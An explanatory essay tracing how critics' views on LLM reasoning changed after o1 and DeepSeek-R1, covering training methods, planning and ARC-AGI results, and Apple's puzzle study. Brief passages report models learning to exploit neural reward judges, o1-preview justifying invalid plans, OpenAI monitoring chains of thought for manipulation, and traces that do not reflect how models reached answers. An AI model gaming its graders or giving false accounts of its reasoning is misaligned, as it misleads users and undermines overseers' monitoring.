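# How the debate over reasoning in language models changed after o1 and DeepSeek-R1

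## How o1 and DeepSeek-R1 differed from earlier language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Both are LLMs that their makers trained further, by trial and error, to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers were already arguing about whether LLMs reason at all. Prominent doubters included Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies automated planning; François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. How much the two models should have changed these critics' minds depends on how the models work and how much of that was new.

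### Next-token prediction and the chain of thought

During training, an LLM receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it minimizes $-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model writes autoregressively, picking a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. This procedure has no separate step for working out an answer, so a model that must give the answer to a word problem as its next token has to do all the arithmetic in a single pass through the network.

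Letting a model write out the steps helps, because each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which it predicts what follows. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, produced it by putting worked examples into the prompt. In one example, reproduced in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a man called Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans, and the solution begins by stating how many balls he started with. With just eight such examples, Google's PaLM model set a record on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to trigger the behavior without examples. Both methods change only the prompt, not the model's weights.

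By mid-2024, LLMs produced fluent and often correct step-by-step solutions, but it was unclear whether this showed that they could reason. Their training text contained an enormous number of worked solutions. A model trained on thousands of problems like Roger's could solve another by adapting those solutions, which Kambhampati called approximate retrieval. Or it might have learned something general enough to count as reasoning. Correct answers and plausible steps on familiar problems fit both explanations equally well. Unfamiliar problems could help distinguish them, but the training sets were so large that it was hard to be sure which problems were unfamiliar.

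### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI trained o1 to use a chain of thought instead of relying on prompts to elicit one. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI credited this training with teaching o1 to split hard steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes and abandon failing approaches.

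The announcement also contained two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose smoothly with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with test-time compute, the computation used while answering. Both plots have a logarithmic compute axis, so steady gains required ever larger increases in compute. Still, this gave developers another way to improve performance besides training a bigger model on more text.

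On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship (a table at the end of OpenAI's announcement gives 9.3%). Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. A version tuned for programming gained even more from extra attempts. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, when OpenAI allowed it 10,000. The model could write correct programs for more of the problems than its first score showed, but it had difficulty producing them within 50 submissions.

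OpenAI disclosed little else about o1. The announcement did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size. Users could read only a model-written summary of the chain of thought, not the raw text. OpenAI said it hid the raw text partly because it wanted to monitor an unaltered chain for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the chain to be presentable. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Outsiders had to infer how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 searches implicitly, by trying out and discarding ideas within one long chain of thought, rather than by running an explicit search algorithm.

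### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) in enough detail for others to imitate. *Nature* published a version of the paper in September 2025 under the title *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a next-token predictor with 671 billion parameters. The team skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, and used a short template to instruct the model to give its reasoning before its answer. In each training cycle, the model wrote 16 answers to the same question, and a program checked each one by comparing the final result with the known one in mathematics or running test cases for code. The program also rewarded answers for following the format. The team did not use another neural network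 to judge reasoning tasks, because models learn to exploit such judges over long training runs.

Next came the comparison within the group. Each answer $i$ receives an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $G$ is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more probable and those of the two wrong answers less so. It does this for the whole answer at once, so a pointless detour on the way to a correct result gets the same credit as the decisive step. If only one answer in four is right, its advantage grows to about +1.73, and a rare success therefore counts for more. If all four are wrong, every reward equals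 the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

To keep training stable, the method caps how much a single update can gain by shifting the probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each, 512 in total, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

Over that run, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, although no one had asked for longer ones. It also began to correct itself in its reasoning traces, the chains of thought it wrote for particular problems. In one trace from partway through training, the model was squaring both sides of an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait" and started over. Guo and colleagues called this an "aha moment" and found that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at one stage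 of training.

R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated more reinforcement learning with more training on examples. R1-Zero was already nearly as good at contest mathematics as the finished R1. On AIME, an early version of R1 trained on the readable examples scored only 59.0%, the next round of reinforcement learning brought the score back to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%.

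### Why an open model changed the argument

DeepSeek released R1's weights and its training method. Anyone with sufficient hardware could run a reasoning model (an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering), read its full chain of thought, or repeat the training on a smaller model. With o1, both critics and defenders had mostly argued about scores. A researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" among AI researchers, and much of the evidence below comes from people who used its training method.

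Openness did not settle whether o1 and R1 were a new kind of system. When answering, both produce a token, append it and compute the next, as GPT-4o does. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI contest, asked whether o1 was a new paradigm and described it as the "think step by step" idea applied to both training and answering. That description is consistent with either view. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate over token-by-token output applies at least as much to a long chain of thought as to a short answer. Kambhampati and Chollet, however, came to see a real change after o1's results on planning problems and those of its successor o3 on ARC-AGI.

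### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

The text used to train V3-Base included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. In DeepSeek's own account, Guo and colleagues wrote that this exposure lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can identify and strengthen the good ones. Sceptics could use this remark, because it describes reinforcement learning as selecting among solutions the base model can already generate and leaves it unclear whether the training adds anything.

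Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, turned the suspicion into an experiment. They gave base models and their trained counterparts many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A problem it gets right one time in a hundred looks hopeless at $k=1$ and has a 92% chance of falling by $k=256$. So pass@1 measures what a user sees, while pass@256 is a rough measure of what lies within the model's reach. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, tested on the competition problems used in its training, they found:

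| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The trained model was four times as likely to be right on a single try, but given enough tries it solved slightly fewer problems than it had before training. The same pattern appeared in coding and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19 problems over many samples, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Lucky guessing does not obviously explain this, because when the team read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. Small models that had imitated R1's traces, however, outperformed their base models no matter how many tries both were given, so models could learn new reasoning patterns from a teacher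 model.

This is strong evidence about the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined. Those runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the one in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model. Someone with a real problem also has no answer key for picking the one good solution out of 256, so the gain in pass@1 matters a lot even if nothing else changed.

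An early objection concerned the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. On that measure, the trained model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But another language model graded the reasoning, and the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, though few, suggest the opposite.

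A more convincing reply is a case where the base model had no correct answers to select from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old Flash game, so no model could have seen solutions in it during training. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary training with all-or-nothing rewards failed, as expected, because the advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group is wrong. The team therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. After about 450 steps with almost no progress, the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100% on puzzles held out from training. It is hard to describe this as drawing out an ability the model already had, unless that includes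 anything it could do with nonzero probability. However, the method needed a hand-designed reward, and in a related set of simulation tasks the trained models remained weak on problems that called for a qualitatively different solution.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) suggests how both findings can be right. The team, which included Xiang Yue rather than the Yang Yue of the earlier study, built small models from scratch to control all their training data. The models first learned arithmetic problems of two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 on such problems but not pass@128, as the sceptics had found. When the team trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose, including on problems of up to 20 operations. Standard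 mathematics and coding tests resemble the problems a model already knows, which would explain why reinforcement learning does so little there to extend the range of problems it can solve.

The choice between saying that reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model and saying that it draws out existing ones may also be a false one. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed about one time in eight, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument in general form. Researchers still dispute how much the model must already know about combining steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that a model which knew two text-transforming functions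 could learn through reinforcement learning to chain them in unseen combinations, while next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. In the experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to build longer chains through reinforcement learning only if it had first seen some two-part examples.

Later work has also shown that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through a training run. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early on, but a larger number stopped being solvable. These losses are also real, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces them to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can commit to a wrong approach before the model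 has sampled a right one.

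## Two critics who revised their views, Kambhampati and Chollet

Kambhampati and Chollet had each built a test that ordinary LLMs failed, and each had an explanation for the failure. When reasoning models did much better, both publicly acknowledged that something had changed. Neither withdrew his claims about earlier models, and both kept reservations that can be checked against later results.

### Kambhampati's renamed blocks

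In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati described what LLMs do as "universal approximate retrieval". On this view, a model can produce a correct plan without working out that the plan will succeed. He compared this to asking a job candidate why manhole covers are round. The answer may have revealed something about the first person to be asked, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

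Kambhampati's test used Blocks World, a standard domain in planning research. Each problem specifies how some blocks are stacked, how they should end up, and which actions are allowed. Each action has preconditions (a block must have nothing on top of it before it can be picked up) and effects. A plan is correct if every action is legal at the point where it occurs and the last one produces the desired arrangement. Kambhampati's group also disguised the problems by replacing the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, while keeping all the preconditions and effects. A planning program solves the disguised version just as easily, because it never uses the meanings of the names. A system that depends on remembered text about stacking blocks loses most of the information it relied on. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems under their ordinary names, and its score collapsed on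 the disguised ones.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave GPT-4 the translation from the disguised wording back into ordinary block language, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. Even if the disguise is unfair because people would also find it confusing, GPT-4 is good at both translating and solving block problems. If it could combine the two, it should have closed much more of the gap between its scores on disguised and ordinary problems.

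Kambhampati also said in the column, in advance, that he would not count a higher score as planning if it came from training a model on many planning problems, because in his view such training turns planning into a memory task. A better score on ordinary blocks problems therefore could not have changed his mind by itself, and the disguised problems were the more informative test.

### What o1 changed

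Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, the early version of o1, within about a week of its release. They used 600 problems, each with three to five blocks, from PlanBench, the benchmark Kambhampati's group had introduced in 2022. Because the usual disguised version of the problems had been public for two years and might have entered the training data, they also made a new version disguised with random strings.

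| Names used in the 600 problems | Best earlier LLM | o1-preview | o1-preview's average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Disguised | 4.3% | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% | 111 seconds |

The last row is the hardest to explain as retrieval, because o1-preview could not have seen those names before. But a system that reasoned only from the rules would have scored the same in all three rows. o1-preview was in between, able to plan without familiar words but much better with them. The random-string problems also used a formal notation instead of English, so the drop from 52.8% to 37.3% may not be due to the names alone. The pattern held outside Blocks World. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a follow-up by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), reported that o1-preview solved 94% of 200 package-delivery problems and 52% of a disguised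 version.

o1-preview did much worse on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 problems with ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps. Occasional errors at a constant rate per step would not explain so large a drop. Even if every one of the original problems had needed only two steps, the fewest any of them did, the 97.8% success rate on them would imply about 98.9% accuracy per step, and therefore about 64% success on a 40-step plan. More blocks also mean more possible moves to consider at each step, and o1-preview seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, which Valmeekam and colleagues thought might have lowered its score.

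o1-preview also often failed to identify problems that had no solution. Of 100 problems that the team made impossible, it identified 27 and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. With random names, it identified 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly labeled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Its output sometimes included a justification for a bad answer. In one case, the justification was that a goal condition should count as met because it had been true earlier in the plan.

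This cost $42 per 100 problems, about 65 times as much as GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each and guaranteed that its plans were correct. The comparison is slightly unfair because someone must first write the problem in a formal language for Fast Downward, but LLMs are good at that kind of translation.

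Kambhampati's group conceded a great deal. They described o1 as fundamentally different from earlier models, calling it an "approximate reasoner" where those had been approximate retrievers. In the follow-up, Valmeekam and colleagues credited it with "System 2-like abilities", a term from psychology for slow, deliberate thought. But they still demanded guarantees that plans were correct. Kambhampati had long recommended having an LLM propose plans and a separate program check them, and the follow-up used o1 in the same way, as a better but still fallible proposer.

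How much of the original dispute remains depends on what reasoning requires. Kambhampati had written in his column that a good hunch is not reasoning unless one can also establish that it is correct. By that standard, o1-preview fell short. But most people would also fall short on a 40-step block problem without paper, and few would conclude that they cannot reason. Demanding guarantees makes sense when deciding whether to let a system run a power plant, but it is less convincing as a definition of reasoning.

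Later models have narrowed the gap with classical planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong classical planner, across a set of competition domains. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, but by less than in earlier studies.

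### Are reasoning traces a record of thinking?

R1's traces were open to read, and in 2025 Kambhampati's group argued that many readers were wrong to take them as a view of the model's thinking.

In their main experiment, in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the team trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the steps that a standard search algorithm takes to solve it, and the resulting path. The team then trained another network on the same mazes, but replaced each trace with one from an unrelated maze. That network found correct paths about as often as the one trained on matching traces, and did better on some kinds of maze not seen in training. Even the network trained on matching traces often wrote an invalid trace and then gave a correct path.

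So a trace can improve a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. R1's training rewarded correct answers, not sound steps, so it gives no particular reason to expect R1's traces to describe its reasoning accurately. It is less certain that the findings from these small networks apply to models like R1. The small networks learned by imitating the output of a search algorithm, while R1 learned by trial and error in ordinary language. A model that can use irrelevant text as scratch space may also still use relevant text for its content. Later tests of much larger models on Chollet's latest benchmark provided some evidence on this question.

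### Chollet's puzzles and o3

Chollet thought that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce almost any skill. He cared instead about how efficiently a system learns something new. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles to measure this, later called ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. A puzzle typically shows three pairs of colored grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver must work out the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid, in at most two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires more background knowledge than small children have, such as an understanding of objects and counting.

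Ordinary LLMs did very poorly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while a simple program that tried combinations of operations could reach up to 50%. Chollet summarized his explanation as "memorize, fetch, apply". In his view, training fills an LLM with millions of small programs for transforming text, and a prompt makes it fetch one and run it. If no stored program fits, the LLM cannot assemble a new one from the old pieces. A bigger model would store more programs but still have this problem. In 2024, he and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a $1 million contest, to test whether AGI needs new ideas. According to ARC Prize (2024), that year's contest raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, short of the 85% needed for the grand prize.

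Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles from the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that "o3 fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", the inability of LLMs to recombine knowledge while answering, and that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

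The cheaper of o3's two runs took 6 samples per puzzle and, by a later estimate, cost $26 for each. The expensive run took 1,024 samples, cost $4,560 per puzzle, and scored about 12 percentage points higher. A person would do a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, and the test puzzles have different rules, but nobody outside OpenAI had tested a version without that training, so how much it helped was unknown. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model.

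Chollet explained the jump without giving up his theory. He proposed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, which are in effect programs written in English, with another model scoring how promising each one is. If so, o3 had the recombining step that he thought LLMs lacked, and its success confirmed that scaling up the earlier approach was not enough.

Chollet said that this was speculation, and DeepSeek's R1 soon made parts of it look unnecessary. R1 backtracks and tries alternatives within a single chain of thought, without the machinery he described, though o3 may have worked differently on the puzzles. He had also written that such systems depend on human-made examples of reasoning, labeled by experts, but R1-Zero, released a month later, used none. His broader claim about scaling held up better, since reinforcement learning was a new ingredient.

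### ARC-AGI-2 and knowledge coverage

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but had harder puzzles, each of which at least two untrained people had solved. By December, according to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, and a program that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers had reached 54%.

Knoop criticized these scores on new grounds, arguing that models were "overfitting on knowledge". Models could not simply have memorized the answers, because the test puzzles were secret, but these puzzles resembled the public ones closely enough that heavy exposure to ARC data would help. His evidence came from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and did not mention ARC or colors, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colors for those numbers.

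That is good evidence that Gemini had seen plenty of ARC material. It does not show how much this helped, and Knoop wrote that he did not know. He also accepted that reasoning models had "non-zero fluid intelligence", or some ability to handle the unfamiliar, so the claim was now about how much they had. A month later, Chollet and colleagues wrote that current reasoning systems could reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covered it well and the results could be checked automatically. They considered long chains of thought as important an invention as the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. But they thought that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the way these systems' reasoning does, and that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction.

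Scores on ARC-AGI-2 kept climbing. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of colored cells and some available actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions a model and people take on each level, so clumsy trial and error scores poorly. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

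ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. Models noticed what an action did but did not work out how it fit into the game. They mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they completed a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next. These failures looked much like the weakness Chollet had always described.

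Part of it came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past actions and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. It also lost its oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened in play. Existing Claude models reached 99% on the public games with this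 harness.

According to The Decoder, the case for the official setup is that it measures the model itself and treats every company's models alike. Both arguments have some force. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so it is odd to compare people with a model whose reasoning has been deleted. But a harness that tells a model to write down rules and test them supplies part of the method that the games were supposed to reveal.

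ARC Prize now reports two scores, one with its standard harness and one with the memory features that the model's own developer provides. For OpenAI's models on the semi-private games, the results are as follows:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
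| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |

The widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two columns, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted. But scores in the standard column alone rose from 0.4% to 62.7% in about four months, so a better harness cannot account for most of the progress. The memory features accounted for nearly all of the remaining difference. With them, Astra scored 96.7% even on its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without them.

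According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with memory features used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had thought that AI systems might complete the games but would need much more exploration than people do.

These games are also relevant to the dispute about reasoning traces. Sol played far better when it could reread its earlier reasoning, although OpenAI changed how old material was handled at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward notes on positions, rules and planned moves, written in its own compressed notation. Text from an unrelated game seems unlikely to have helped as much. The content of the text therefore seems to matter for large models on long tasks. Kambhampati's narrower warning still holds,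 because notes can be useful without accurately explaining why a model chose a particular move.

### Did Chollet move the goalposts?

Each time models have caught up with one ARC-AGI benchmark, Chollet's organization has produced a harder one and said that AGI has not arrived. Critics could fairly suspect that no result would ever satisfy him. Readers can check that suspicion against several commitments he made in his December 2024 post on o3.

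He wrote there that passing ARC-AGI would not amount to AGI, a point he said he had made dozens of times that year. ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022 and work on a third benchmark had begun, so he did not invent the later benchmarks to explain away o3's result. He expected o3 to score perhaps under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. He also promised to keep the grand prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%.

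ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set the 2026 target at 85% on secret puzzles, within strict computing limits. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed that mark in the results released on December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. The winning systems are open source and run offline. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had written that closing the efficiency gap on these puzzles would take fundamental science and new ideas. Either the contestants found those ideas within eleven months, or closing the gap depended more on engineering than Chollet thought.

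Chollet's criterion for AGI itself is harder to test. In the same post on o3, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a sensible standard, but no single score can show that a model has met it, since someone may always think of another task. Still, such tasks have become much harder for sceptics to find. In March 2026, finding them required a new game-based format, and by September a model was playing those games more efficiently than people.

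ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test invention, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. Chollet will be applying his 2024 criterion again only if ordinary people find these tasks easy. Otherwise, he will have replaced it with a test that most people would fail too.

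## Two critics who held their views, Marcus and LeCun

At the end of 2025, Marcus and LeCun both still thought that LLMs would not lead to human-level intelligence, but they disagreed about deep learning. When Marcus wrote that it was "hitting a wall", LeCun joked that cars with AI driving assistance "aren't hitting walls", as Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025). Marcus wants to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. LeCun has called such approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, according to Scientific American, and wants a different kind of network. Evidence for one critic's position therefore doesn't necessarily support the other's.

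### Marcus and the training distribution

Marcus's central claim, which he dates to 1998, is that neural networks generalize within their training distribution, the range of examples they learned from, but tend to break down outside it. Similarly, a curve fitted to data points between 0 and 10 may be very accurate at 7.3, even if no data point was there, and useless at 50. As evidence, *A knockout blow for LLMs?* cited the failures of early networks on simple mathematics and sentence prediction, and Marcus's 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

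A symbolic program avoids this problem because its rules contain variables. A rule for adding two numbers works for any two numbers, including ones nobody has added before. Marcus therefore favors neurosymbolic AI, in which networks recognize patterns and symbolic components help with planning and reasoning. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church", meaning that it includes many different approaches.

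The release of o1 did not change Marcus's mind. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he pointed to Kambhampati's results on longer block problems as a sign that performance drops sharply as problems grow. In June 2025, a team at Apple gave him much more evidence of this kind.

### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made harder by changing one number, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps the positions of red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was Blocks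 World.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller R1 model. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same puzzle size even when given the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a method should take much less computation than inventing one.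 But if a model can already produce the method but fails to carry it out, supplying the method should make little difference.

Claude's results on two puzzles fit Marcus's argument particularly well. The model was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of the larger river crossings.

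### Did the models run out of space?

Moving $n$ disks requires moving the $n-1$ smaller ones out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the smaller ones back on top. The number of moves therefore slightly more than doubles with each disk, and the minimum is $2^n - 1$. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a rebuttal written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move. That gives:

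| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | no |

Lawsen was right that no model could have written out the largest solutions, and Apple's revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 disks. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only 4% of the output limit. Marcus made the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

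Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and proposed that the models were choosing to stop. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but a model that merely stops early leaves a correct, unfinished list of moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

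Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation more directly by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks on. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

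The critics had a stronger case about River Crossing. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs. That reply has not held up well as a claim about reasoning models in general. Apple's three-pair puzzle used a two-person boat, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini had little trouble with two-person boats. Gemini also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, puzzles that can be solved in far fewer ways. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking a puzzle requires.

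*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with randomly labeled disks, where models cannot rely on a memorized list of moves. The paper attributes the collapse to small random errors that accumulate, because the scores follow the curve that such errors would produce. If so, the models were failing to carry out long procedures exactly, which is a narrower weakness than an inability to reason.

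Independent mistakes at a constant rate would not fully explain Apple's results, though. By Marcus's account, Claude solved somewhat under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. At a constant error rate, an 80% chance of completing the 127 moves for seven disks implies about a 64% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight. Mistakes must therefore have become more likely as the puzzle grew.

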